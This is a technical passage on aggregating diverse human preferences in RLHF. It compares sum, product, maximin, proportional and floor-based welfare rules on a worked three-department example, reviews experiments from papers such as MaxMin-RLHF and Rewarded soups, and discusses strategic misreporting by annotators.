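The main argument for the sum is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, which Aouad and colleagues use to justify maximising average utility in RLHF. The theorem assumes that individuals and society all rank uncertain prospects by expected utility, that society treats everyone alike, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. Society must then rank prospects by the sum of individual utilities. The indifference condition means that society's valuation can depend only on individual utilities. Society's and individuals' valuations are both averages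 over a lottery's possible outcomes, so the link between them must be linear, and equal treatment gives everyone the same weight. Critics usually attack the requirement that society maximise expected utility. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that such a society is indifferent between giving a benefit to one person outright and tossing a coin to decide who gets it.

The product has the advantage that rescaling one group's utilities doesn't change which policy is chosen. If one department reported all its utilities doubled, every policy's product would rise by the same factor. The product also gives more weight to gains for groups that are doing badly. Its logarithm is $\sum_g n_g \log U_g$, so a small gain for group $g$ counts in proportion to $n_g/U_g$. Under a policy that always gives $X$, that weight is 1.5 for D2, 0.4 for D1 and 0.25 for D3.

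Maximin follows the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for arrangements that make the worst-off as well off as possible. Its appeal is that a majority cannot outvote a badly served group. Group size does not affect the result, so D3 would have the same influence with one user as with 15.

Applied to the three departments, the measures disagree about which single style is best.

| Measure | $X$ | $Y$ | $Z$ |
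|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.625 | 0.485 | 0.46 |
| Geometric mean | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Minimum | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The sum and the product pick $X$, and maximin picks $Z$. Within the family, $X$ remains the choice until $\alpha$ falls to about $-1.2$, so preferring $Z$ requires a strong aversion to inequality.

A policy can also mix styles, and then the best policy is different under each of the three rules. Each row below shows the best policy under one rule and what it gives a user in each department.

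| Rule | Best policy | D1 | D2 | D3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | always $X$ | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.625 |
| Product | about 80% $X$, 20% $Y$ | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.597 |
| Maximin | 12.5% $X$, 7.5% $Y$, 80% $Z$ | 0.4825 | 0.4825 | 0.4825 | 0.4825 |

The maximin mixture serves the worst-off department better than any single style does, but it lowers the average substantially. Compared with always giving $X$, each user in D2 gains 0.18, each user in D1 loses 0.52, and each user in D3, the smallest department, loses 0.12. The product lowers the average much less, but D2 gains only 0.06.

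The mixture appears only if the developer takes the minimum after averaging over the policy's answers, as in the formula above. Some systems instead score each answer by the lowest reward any group gives it, then maximise the average score. In the example, the policy then always answers $Z$, which gives D1 only 0.4. With the sum, averaging before or after combining the groups' rewards gives the same result.

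### Comparing one group's utility with another's

The example assumes that 0.5 means the same in every department. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) makes the same assumption about its participants "for simplicity". Fitted rewards do not justify this assumption, because the gap between two fitted scores is the utility gap multiplied by the group's choice sharpness. A group that chooses more consistently therefore looks as if it cares more. If the choice sharpness of D2's users were a little over twice everybody else's, the sum of the fitted rewards would be higher for $Y$ than for $X$, although nobody's utilities had changed.

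A common fix is to rescale each group's rewards to run from 0 for its worst answer to 1 for its best. This assumes that every group has equally much at stake. Rescaling stretches D2's mild preferences, which span only 0.3, to the full range, and $X$'s lead over $Y$ in the average falls from 0.140 to 0.033. Maximin changes even more. Every style now scores 0 for some department, so neither the minimum nor the product can now distinguish between single styles. In the best maximin mixture, $Z$'s share drops from 80 per cent to under 10, with the rest split almost evenly between $X$ and $Y$.

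The product rule also depends on where zero is set, which comparisons can't determine because they reveal only differences in utility. Subtracting 0.2 from all of D2's utilities would not change its users' choices, and it would lower the sum equally for every policy. But the geometric means would become 0.33 for $X$, 0.355 for $Y$ and 0.363 for $Z$, so the best single style under the product rule would switch from $X$ to $Z$. Zhong and colleagues add a fixed constant to all rewards to keep them positive, and they warn that a different constant can change which policy is best. *TriAlign* (2026), which trains on the product of several social groups' rewards, also moves the zero by adding a small constant to each reward for numerical stability.

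The sum therefore requires a common unit across groups, the product requires a meaningful zero for each group, and the minimum requires both. The product rule comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining, where the natural zero is what each party would get if negotiations failed. For a shared model, the zero could be the value to each department of the untuned model, or of whatever the department could buy elsewhere. A policy that leaves any group below its zero has no usable score under the product rule, so the rule can consider only policies from which every group gains.

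Park and colleagues combine fitted rewards directly. As a later paper restates it, their family of rules gives an answer the score

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\Big(\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} e^{\gamma r_g}\Big),$$

where $G$ is the number of groups. This approaches the highest group reward for large positive $\gamma$ and the lowest for large negative $\gamma$, and becomes the plain average at $\gamma = 0$. Negative rewards cause no difficulty here, but a shift in one group's zero still changes the result unless $\gamma = 0$. Park and colleagues also let annotators state a probability for each answer instead of choosing one. In a standard extension of the Bradley–Terry model to more than two answers, these probabilities are proportional to $e^{r_g}$, so averaging the rewards amounts to taking the geometric mean of the stated probabilities and rescaling them to add up to one.

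### Training for the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF turns the maximin rule into a training procedure, with the objective

$$\max_\pi \; \min_g \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_g(x,y)\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

In each round, the developer estimates every group's average reward under the current policy, finds the lowest, and takes one ordinary reinforcement-learning step to increase that group's reward. In the example, a policy that mostly gives $X$ serves D2 worst, so training pushes towards $Y$ until D3 becomes the worst off, then back towards $X$. Because both departments like $Z$ nearly as much as their favourites, alternating between them tends to increase $Z$'s share too.

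Chakraborty and colleagues motivate the method with what they call an impossibility result for a single reward. For a group that makes up a share $\eta_u$ of the population, they prove that the distance between the pooled reward's parameters and the group's own is at least

$$\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D},$$

where $D$ limits the size of the features and $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. With two groups, $\epsilon$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that their preference distributions give to the same event. A small and unusual group therefore suffers the greatest mismatch, and a second step of the proof turns this into a minimum loss of reward for that group. The loss is relative to a policy tuned for that group alone. When groups truly disagree, no shared policy can match every group's private ideal, including the one that MaxMin-RLHF produces.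 The theorem shows that pooling has a cost for distinctive minorities, but it doesn't show that maximin removes it.

The first MaxMin-RLHF experiment used GPT-2, a small early language model, to write film reviews. Eighty per cent of the simulated annotators preferred positive reviews and 20 per cent preferred short ones. Pooled RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy case because the majority hardly cared about length and the minority hardly cared about tone, so one review could please both groups.

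A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, and GPT-4 simulated annotators who followed contrasting instructions. When the two groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted 70 per cent of the second group's choices correctly. When the first group was ten times as large, that accuracy fell to 42 per cent, which is below chance. The table shows how often the tuned models' answers beat those of the untuned model, with GPT-4 judging on behalf of each group. P1, P2 and P3 are different pairs of groups.

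| Training | P1: A | P1: B | P2: A | P2: B | P3: A | P3: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% | 54.5% | 56.0% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| Pooled, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% | 53.7% | 54.0% | 55.9% | 52.6% |
| Pooled, A ten times as large | 55.1% | 45.1% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 56.0% | 45.0% |

Group B does 10 to 15 points better under MaxMin-RLHF than under pooled training on unbalanced data, with no visible loss for group A. However, the MaxMin models appear to have learned their rewards from equally large groups, so the second row is a fairer comparison. There, group B gains 2 to 8 points. The test used only 50 prompts, so differences of that size could easily be chance, although group B does better under MaxMin-RLHF in all three pairs.

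Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, tested maximin when the worst-off group is also rare in the data. Maximin then relies most heavily on the reward model trained on the fewest comparisons. Their alternative keeps the maximin objective, but the groups' reward models share a layer trained on everyone's comparisons, and only a small final part is specific to each group. They again used film reviews, with a minority that wanted text to be both positive and short. They also used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a minority that wanted step-by-step explanations rather than brief ones. The table gives the minority's average score.

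| Minority's share of data | Reviews: MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews: shared layer | Mathematics: MaxMin-RLHF | Mathematics: shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Maximin training on the true rewards would have given the minority 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics, so much of MaxMin-RLHF's shortfall comes from badly estimated rewards rather than the maximin rule. The shared layer helps most when the minority is very small. On mathematics it does worse once the minority supplies 15 per cent of the data, perhaps because the minority then has enough comparisons for a good model of its own and sharing makes that model less accurate. MaxMin-RLHF's uneven scores at the smallest shares suggest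 that results vary considerably between training runs.

Collecting more data from poorly understood groups would address the same weakness. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) uses a welfare objective to divide a limited budget of human feedback among types of users, based on how good the preference labels for each type already are. Zhong and colleagues apply welfare functions to the policy rather than to the collection of feedback.

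### How much the rule matters in practice

Bakker and colleagues ran the most direct test with real people and found no difference between the rules. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter language model to write statements that a small group could agree on. Four or five British participants wrote short opinions on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. The model drafted 16 statements, and a reward model used each person's opinion to predict how strongly they would agree with each draft. A welfare function then used these predictions to select one statement. Participants rated the selected statements on a seven-point scale.

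The method worked well with the sum as its welfare function. Participants preferred its statements to those of the same model without fine-tuning more than 70 per cent of the time, and they preferred its best statement to the best opinion written by another member of the group in 65 per cent of cases. People whose opinions the researchers had secretly left out agreed with the statements about half a point less, so the statements reflected the particular group.

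Bakker and colleagues compared the sum, the product and the minimum, and found that no rule did reliably better than the others, even on the measure it maximises. The only clear difference was that statements chosen by the sum got higher minimum ratings than statements chosen by the minimum. The researchers suggest that selecting for average agreement already wins over dissenters. In 41 per cent of the rounds that began with people on opposite sides, one of the statements got at least mild agreement from everybody. Unlike a choice between three fixed styles, a written statement can include something for each person. Prediction error may also have contributed, because the lowest of several noisy predictions is often low by mistake.

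A more recent comparison also found small differences between the rules. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) trained Gemma-2B to predict how people in different countries answer Pew Research Center survey questions. Each country scored the model's predictions, and training combined these scores using the average, the minimum, the maximum or an adaptive rule that favours countries the model has served badly so far. All four rules usually reached about 0.99 on a 0-to-1 index of equal treatment when the researchers measured how closely the predicted and actual answer shares matched.

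Ranking the answers was harder. In one set of runs, the worst-served country scored 0.47 under plain averaging, 0.45 under both the adaptive rule and the maximum, and 0.44 under the minimum, even though the minimum is meant to protect the worst-served country. Srewa and colleagues recommend the adaptive rule, but in these runs its advantage over plain averaging was in the average score, 0.61 against 0.58. They acknowledge that the survey may contain little serious conflict between countries.

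The choice of rule matters more when groups' interests are harder to reconcile. Zhong and colleagues simulated 24 groups in three clusters, choosing among nine answers to each of three prompts. Pooled reward models fell well short of the best possible product of group rewards however much data they had, while rewards estimated separately with a shared structure came steadily closer as data increased. The policy based on the separate rewards also beat the pooled one on the average and minimum group reward. On a dataset of real preferences from 2,387 annotators, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) found that the policy with the highest total welfare harmed some of them. Guaranteeing each person a minimum level of welfare prevented this, but average welfare fell further as the guarantee rose.

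Rawat notes that some connections between these training methods and social choice theory still rest on preprints and are not settled practice. The evidence so far suggests that a developer should first check whether any available answer can satisfy everybody. If one can, better reward estimates will probably help more than a different welfare function.

### Merging separately trained models

Where there is a trade-off, the developer may want to see it before choosing a rule. The Pareto front shows the trade-off as the set of policies that cannot improve one group's reward without lowering another's. Developers usually trace it by picking a weight for each group, training on the weighted sum of rewards, and repeating with different weights. This takes many training runs, and the resulting policy can change abruptly as the weights change. In the example, without a KL penalty, a weighted sum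 selects a single style for almost any weights. All three styles tie, with a weighted reward of 0.4825, only when the weights are exactly 17.5 per cent for D1, 62.5 per cent for D2 and 20 per cent for D3, and the maximin mixture is then one of many equally good solutions.

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, found a much cheaper way. The developer trains one model per reward, all from the same starting model, and then averages their parameters:

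$$\theta(w) = \sum_g w_g\,\theta_g, \qquad w_g \ge 0, \quad \sum_g w_g = 1.$$

Three departments need three training runs, after which each choice of $w$ gives a new model with almost no extra computation. The merged model is no larger or slower than the models it combines.

It is surprising that averaging the models' parameters works, since a network's output depends on its parameters in a very nonlinear way. Rame and colleagues hypothesize that the merged model scores at least as well on each reward as the weighted average of the separate models' scores, and that the merged models together cover the Pareto front. They prove that both hypotheses hold approximately when the rewards are quadratic functions of the parameters with compatible curvature, which is a reasonable approximation when fine-tuning changes the parameters only slightly. Models trained from scratch end up with parameters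 that are too far apart to average this way.

They tested the method on LLaMA-7b, a language model from Meta, with two reward models for summaries, one for completeness and one for factual accuracy. They compared merging with repeated training on weighted sums of the two rewards, measuring the area between each front and an ideal point, so smaller is better. For news articles the area was 0.367 with merging and 0.340 with repeated training, and for Reddit posts it was 1.176 and 1.186. Merging, which needed only two training runs, was thus slightly worse for news and slightly better for Reddit. But completeness and accuracy are compatible goals, so these results are little evidence of how well merging works for groups that want opposite things. Averaging parameters is also different from alternating between the groups' favourite styles, so merging a terse model with a long-winded one might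 produce answers of medium length that neither group likes.

Another option is to combine the models' outputs. Under a KL penalty, the policy trained for group $g$ is proportional to $\pi_0\,e^{r_g/\lambda}$. Multiplying these policies together with weights $w_g$ gives

$$\prod_g \pi_g(y \mid x)^{w_g} \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_g w_g\,r_g(x,y)\Big),$$

which is exactly the policy that training on the weighted sum of rewards would produce. This requires the same starting model and the same $\lambda$ for every group, and a system that applied the formula directly would have to run all the models for every answer. *MPO* (2025) also works with policies that are already trained, as a cheaper alternative to both MaxMin-RLHF and training on weighted sums.

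Sometimes the developer wants a single training run with fixed weights. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, note that a weighted loss may miss an update that would improve every objective. Their method adjusts each update to reduce conflicts between objectives and learns directly from comparisons, without reward models. On summarisation and safety tasks with models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, it achieved better trade-offs than earlier methods.

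Merging lets the developer postpone the choice of welfare function. The developer can use each department's reward model to score a few dozen merged models on sample prompts, then pick the one with the highest sum, product or minimum. The departments could also read the merged models' answers before agreeing on a rule, which would help reveal a reward model whose scale is misleading.

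## Proportional outcomes and guaranteed minimums for minorities

A minority can want two kinds of protection from a shared model. One is influence in proportion to its numbers, so that a group with 15 per cent of users decides about 15 per cent of the answers. The other is a floor, a minimum level of welfare that the model must give every group, however small. In the table below, the proportional policy uses each style in proportion to the share of users who rank it first. The floor policy has the highest average welfare among policies that give every department at least 0.4.

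| Policy | Mixture | D1 | D2 | D3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | always $X$ | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.625 |
| Proportional | 55% $X$, 45% $Y$ | 0.775 | 0.435 | 0.375 | 0.562 |
| Floor of 0.4 | 2/3 $X$, 1/3 $Y$ | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.578 |

Proportional influence helps D2 but hurts D3, the smallest department. Users in D3 have the same favourite style as those in D1, so they previously got it in every answer. Now 45 per cent of answers come in the style they like least. A proportional rule doesn't account for this loss because it uses only first choices. A floor on utility would, but the developer would have to know users' utilities and decide what level is acceptable.

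### How tuning shrinks a minority's share

Ordinary training guarantees minorities neither proportional outcomes nor a minimum. As the 60–40 example showed, strong tuning can nearly erase a minority's preferences from the policy's outputs even when the reward model records them correctly. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme form "preference collapse", where the policy ignores the minority's preferences almost entirely. Without any penalty, even a 51–49 split in preferences becomes a 100–0 split in outputs.

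A larger KL weight only partly solves the problem, because it pulls the policy towards the starting model. At $\lambda = 1$, the tuned odds between two answers are the starting odds multiplied by the odds that the reward model implies. Suppose annotators prefer answer $B$ to answer $A$ by 60 to 40, but the starting model gives $A$ nine times as often as $B$. The tuned odds of $A$ to $B$ are $9 \times \tfrac{40}{60} = 6$, so the policy still gives $A$ 86 per cent of the time. The tuned odds match the reward model's odds only if the starting model gives both answers equally often. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B, the starting model usually gave one answer almost all the probability. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since every extra word makes a text less probable.

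The alternative replaces the KL penalty with a reward for variety, $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$. The best policy is then proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$, so its odds of producing one answer over another match the preference odds given by the reward model. This failed badly on the small model OPT-1.3B when applied to every possible text, because meaningless strings vastly outnumber sensible answers and each gets some probability. A second version applies the new term only to answers that are reasonably likely under the starting model.

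They measured the mismatch as the KL divergence between the tuned model's and the reward model's probabilities for a pair of answers. It fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. These figures reflect more than majority rule. A policy that only exaggerated the reward model's preference would have a divergence of at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ on any pair. Most of the 2.23 must therefore come from pairs where the tuned model gave the higher-scoring answer too little probability, which points to bias inherited from the starting model. The measure also compares the tuned model with the reward model rather than with the annotators, so it leaves out any error from pooling the annotators' judgements.

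Collapse affects more than contested opinions. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives the example of a person who hardly cares which of two synonyms a sentence contains. The fitted rewards for the two words are nearly equal, yet strong tuning makes the model use one of them almost every time.

Researchers have often found that tuned models give less varied answers. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), making the model's word choices more random after training does not restore the lost variety. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' answers are too varied for the task, and that in some model families most of the narrowing happens while the model learns from example answers, before any preference tuning. Varied output is only a rough sign of fair treatment,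 since a model can phrase the majority's view in many ways.

### Estimating shares from anonymous comparisons

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tries to give each answer a probability proportional to the number of people who rank it first. It uses only anonymous comparisons, which are not enough to determine those numbers exactly. For example, in another group of 100 users, 40 might rank $X > Y > Z$, 30 $Y > Z > X$, 15 $Y > X > Z$ and 15 $Z > X > Y$. Their comparisons would exactly match those of the three departments, even though 15 of these users rank $Z$ first and nobody in the departments does.

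Comparisons do supply an upper limit. Everyone whose favourite is $y$ will pick it against any rival, so that group can be no larger than $y$'s share in its worst contest. The method calculates this limit for every answer and sets the probabilities in proportion:

$$u(y) = \min_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z), \qquad \pi(y) = \frac{u(y)}{\sum_z u(z)}.$$

For the departments, the limits are 0.55 for $X$, 0.45 for $Y$ and 0.15 for $Z$. They add up to 1.15, so the policy gives $X$ 48 per cent of the time, $Y$ 39 per cent and $Z$ 13 per cent. Each favourite gets at least $1/1.15$, or 87 per cent, of its proportional share, and the developer can calculate this guarantee from the comparisons alone. The average utility falls to 0.549, partly because the policy must allow for possible supporters of $Z$.

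The guarantee weakens as the number of answers, $M$, grows. If every pairwise contest is a tie, the population could consist of two equal camps with opposite rankings, and any two of the answers could be their favourites. The safest choice is to give every answer a probability of $1/M$, which is $2/M$ of the proportional share of one half for each camp's favourite. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on comparisons can guarantee a larger fraction for every population, so with ten answers the guarantee can be at most one fifth of the proportional share.

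They also prove that their rule has four properties:

- Moving an answer up somebody's ranking never lowers its probability.
- If everyone prefers one answer to another, the policy favours the first.
- Every answer that somebody ranks first gets at least some fraction of its proportional share.
- A group that misreports its preferences cannot raise its favourite's probability above the midpoint between its true share and 1.

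Pooled RLHF and Nash learning both lack the last two properties. No rule can be proportional and also always choose a Condorcet winner. In the departments example, choosing the Condorcet winner gives D2's favourite nothing. A developer can set a compromise between the two by multiplying each $u(y)$ by $e^{\kappa u(y)}$ before rescaling. At $\kappa = 10$, $X$ gets 77 per cent and $Y$ gets 23 per cent, and $X$'s share approaches 100 per cent as $\kappa$ grows.

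One experiment used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Pooled RLHF recommended films that won 78 per cent of comparisons against a random film, but it never recommended some people's favourites. The proportional rule's recommendations won only 60 per cent, but it gave every favourite at least 49 per cent of its proportional share. Kim and colleagues then tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model. One dataset contained simulated people's favourites among ten colours. For two others, GPT-4.1 simulated groups that differed in expertise or preferred style. The table compares the method with DPO. "Lowest share" means the smallest fraction of its proportional share that any group received.

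| Test | Proportional: wins | Proportional: lowest share | DPO: wins | DPO: lowest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 62% | 9% | 86% | 0% |
| Expertise | 76% | 14% | 77% | 13% |
| Style | 84% | 50% | 85% | 38% |

In the colour test, the method lost a quarter of the wins and still left one group with 9 per cent of its share. In the expertise test, it made almost no difference. The researchers attribute the weaker contrast in the last two tests to noise in GPT-4.1's sorting of the answers, and they describe the results as initial evidence.

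Near-duplicates distort this rule too. If we add a paraphrase of $X$ that half the users prefer to the original, each version has a limit of 0.5, and their combined probability is 62.5 per cent instead of 48 per cent.

### Several rewards in place of one

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, keep disagreement by learning a small set of reward functions, each with a weight, and tuning a separate policy on each. They call the set pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the rewards that prefer $y$ to $z$ have a combined weight equal to the share of annotators who do. With weights $a_j$ that add up to one, the calibration error is

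$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_j a_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(y) > r_j(z)\big] - P(y \succ z)\Big)^2\Big],$$

averaged over prompts and pairs of answers from the starting model.

For the departments, with the three pairs counted equally, the best single ranking is $X > Y > Z$, which has an error of 0.1425. Using two rewards, $X > Y > Z$ with weight 0.55 and $Y > Z > X$ with weight 0.45, reduces the error to 0.0075. Together they match the users' preferences on both pairs that involve $X$ and miss only on $Y$ against $Z$. But neither reward resembles D3, whose users prefer $Z$ to $Y$, so calibration error can be low even when the rewards leave out a small group.

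Finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard even for one prompt with every share known, so probably no fast general method exists. However, a small set can be approximately calibrated. If a developer could copy the preferences of $k$ randomly chosen annotators, the expected squared error would be at most $1/(4k)$. Some set of 25 rewards therefore has a squared error of 0.01 or less, which corresponds to a typical miss of at most ten percentage points.

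The set does not have to match the real groups. The 100 imaginary users who produce the same comparisons as the departments would also be a perfectly calibrated set, and a system that drew its rewards from them would favour $Z$ 15 per cent of the time. Halpern and colleagues accept this and argue that demographic groups predict preferences poorly anyway, since people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply.

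A calibrated set may also contain a reward that most people would find objectionable, but a developer can provably remove extreme rewards with limited error. A reward is extreme if it disagrees with a random annotator more than $c$ times as often as the best possible reward does, for a chosen $c \ge 2$. In a perfectly calibrated set, extreme rewards have a combined weight of at most $1/(c-1)$, and removing them leaves an error of at most $1/(c-1)^2$. Removal helps most where people largely agree. In the departments, the best ranking already disagrees with users on 35 per cent of comparisons, so no ranking could disagree three times as often. Removal is a deliberate exception to proportionality, because a view that few people hold and most reject loses its share.

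In practice the developer trains the rewards one after another, each on the error that the earlier ones left. This requires several votes on each comparison. Halpern and colleagues trained eight rewards on each of four datasets, starting from Llama-3-8B. Two to four rewards together matched the recorded votes better than any single reward that predicts one winner per comparison could, and the gains tapered off at about six. This is a modest test because it left out a single Bradley–Terry reward, which also predicts percentages. The rewards within a set ranked new answers differently, but the researchers used those rankings in place of tuned policies, so they did not test whether the final models would preserve the disagreement.

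### Floors and the impact of a model

A proportional share can still be a bad deal, as D3 found. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* shows how to limit each person's loss directly. It assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, with personal weights $\theta_n$. On each occasion $z$, the model chooses between two answers whose features differ by $\Delta_z$, and it picks the first with probability $\sigma(\theta \cdot \Delta_z)$, where $\theta$ is the model's own set of weights. The person's welfare is their average gain over a coin toss:

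$$U_n = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[(\theta_n \cdot \Delta_z)\big(\sigma(\theta \cdot \Delta_z) - \tfrac12\big)\Big] = \theta_n \cdot \psi, \qquad \psi = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\big(\sigma(\theta \cdot \Delta_z) - \tfrac12\big)\Delta_z\Big].$$

The vector $\psi$, the model's impact, measures how much more of each feature people get than if a coin toss chose each answer. Suppose the first answer always has one more unit of detail and one less of warmth than the second, and the model picks it 80 per cent of the time. The impact is 0.3 for detail and −0.3 for warmth. Someone who values detail at 2 and warmth at 1 gains 0.3, while someone who values them at 1 and 3 loses 0.6.

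Welfare is a linear function of the model's impact, although it is a complicated function of the model's weights. The achievable impacts form a convex region with flat sides, and each point inside it corresponds to exactly one model of this kind. A floor for person $n$ is the condition $\theta_n \cdot \psi \ge b_n$, which cuts the region along a plane. Maximizing average welfare while meeting every floor is therefore a linear program, which computers can solve easily.

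The developer would get the same solution without floors by increasing some people's weights in the average. Only people who end up exactly at their floor can receive extra weight. This also holds for the departments, where utility is linear in the probabilities of the three styles. Always giving $X$ leaves D2 at 0.3. Moving probability to $Y$ lowers average utility by 0.47 for each unit that D2 gains, and moving it to $Z$ lowers it by 0.83, so the policy uses $Y$ until D2 reaches its floor of 0.4. It then gives $Y$ in a third of its answers, and the average falls from 0.625 to 0.578. Adding 0.47 to D2's weight of 0.45, which makes each user in D2 count about twice, has the same effect, since $X$ and $Y$ then tie and the floor determines the mixture.

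Raising the floor above 0.4125 lowers the average faster, because D3 then also needs protection and the policy has to include $Z$. Each further 0.01 on the floor lowers the average by 0.013, compared with 0.005 before. The highest floor that any policy can meet is 0.4825, which the maximin solution achieves.

In the impact framework, a welfare floor of zero guarantees that nobody does worse than they would under a coin toss. This floor can always be met, because a model that tosses coins meets it. It also doesn't require comparing one person's utility with another's, since doubling someone's weights does not change whether their welfare is negative. The developer still needs such comparisons to maximise average welfare subject to the floor.

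The researchers applied this to Community Alignment, a dataset of more than 200,000 comparisons from people in five countries. They kept the 2,387 annotators with at least 20 comparisons, described each answer by 15 interpretable features, and fitted separate feature weights for each person. They then calculated how each person would fare if a model chose between the recorded answers under different rules, with preferences scaled up until choices were almost free of noise. The people mentioned earlier, whom the highest-average policy harmed, did worse than if a coin toss had chosen the answers. So did some people under pooled training, and some when a randomly drawn person decided each choice. Floors kept everyone at or above the chosen level, but they lowered average welfare because of a small number of people. If any one of them had been left out, the model could have moved back towards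 what suited everyone else.

Letting a random person decide is the purest form of proportional influence. On Community Alignment, it lost 26.0 per cent of the best achievable average gain over a coin toss. On three other datasets, the loss ranged from 15.7 per cent for kidney allocation decisions, where majorities were largest, to 41.8 per cent for trolley problems, where they were narrowest. Pooled training has much the same effect in this framework. Its scores match the annotators' choices on average, so people fare as they would if a randomly drawn annotator decided, provided that the model chooses with the fitted probabilities and no further tuning sharpens them.

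The floors apply to each person's welfare as estimated from their fitted weights, so they protect people only as well as those weights describe them. A weighted sum of length and detail can't accurately describe someone who likes detail in short answers and hates it in long ones, though a richer set of features could include the combination. On Community Alignment, adding squared features as a check raised the accuracy of predictions of individual choices from 74.5 to 77.3 per cent but made the predictions worse calibrated. If the richer description were true, acting on the simple one would lose only 4.0 per cent of total welfare. But the two descriptions' estimates of each person's welfare had a correlation of only 0.79, so some people could be below the floor without the developer knowing. The guarantee also assumes that the developer knows which requests users will make, and it holds exactly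 only if training leaves the features fixed. The test did not include fine-tuning a language model.

### A user who sees one answer

Shares and floors are both averages over many answers, so they don't guarantee what a user gets in any single answer. Under the proportional mixture, someone in D2 who makes ten requests will almost certainly get $Y$ at least once, but someone who makes a single important request has a 55 per cent chance of getting their least favourite style. The overall proportions would also be the same if the system drew a style once for each user and kept to it, which would leave over half of D2 with $X$ permanently.

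The mixture also gives fewer users their favourite answer, on average, than always giving $X$. When it gives 55 per cent $X$ and 45 per cent $Y$, the chance that a random user gets their favourite is $0.55^2 + 0.45^2$, or 50.5 per cent, compared with 55 per cent if the model always gives $X$. This is because the mixture often gives D1 the answer D2 prefers, and vice versa. The mixture can be justified only by giving everyone a chance of getting their favourite, or by the value of variety itself, which matters more for story ideas than for medical advice.

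Halpern and colleagues suggest two other ways to use a set of policies. The system can let each user choose a policy, so the outcome doesn't depend on luck, provided the user knows what to ask for. It can also show several answers side by side or merge them into one statement. This works well for questions of opinion, where a user can learn from the other side's view, but a user who wanted a two-sentence answer gains nothing from also receiving a two-page one. For highly contested subjects, they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reflecting the population's views.

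A floor can apply to each answer instead of the average. The mixture that guarantees D2 an average of 0.4 gives D2's users only 0.3 in two answers out of three. Only style $Z$ gives every department at least 0.4 in every answer, and always using it lowers the overall average from 0.578 to 0.46.

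## Misreported preferences, and rules that resist them without payments

The methods described so far assume that people report their preferences truthfully, but someone who knows how training works can sometimes gain by lying. When the three departments choose without noise, pooled training favours $Y$, which is worth 0.5 to each user in D1. If D1's users falsely report $X > Z > Y$, the Borda scores become 0.55 for $X$, 0.50 for $Z$ and 0.45 for $Y$, so $X$ wins and each D1 user's utility doubles to 1. It is enough for 21 of D1's 40 users to lie.

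This lie happens to raise the average utility of all 100 users from 0.485 to 0.625. But if D2's users respond by misreporting their ranking as $Z > Y > X$, then $Z$ wins, and D2 gets 0.5 instead of the 0.3 it would get from $X$. Both departments are now worse off than if everyone had been honest, and the model uses the style with the lowest average utility. D1 would then do best to report its true ranking again, after which D2 would do best to do the same. Each department's best report therefore depends on what it expects the other to report.

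Under a strategyproof rule, people don't need to guess what others will report, because honesty is best for each person whatever the others do. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that dictatorships are the only strategyproof voting rules that accept any rankings, always name one winner, and allow at least three alternatives to win. With two alternatives, majority voting is strategyproof because a false vote can only help the alternative the voter likes less.

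Gibbard extended the result to randomised rules in 1977. He showed that every strategyproof randomised rule is a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either uses one person's ballot or chooses between two fixed alternatives. If the rule must also pick any alternative that everyone ranks first, the only option is random dictatorship, which draws a person with probabilities fixed in advance and picks that person's favourite. Drawing each of the 100 users with equal probability produces the proportional policy from the previous section, 55 per cent $X$ and 45 per cent $Y$, and D1's lie about $Y$ has no effect on it.

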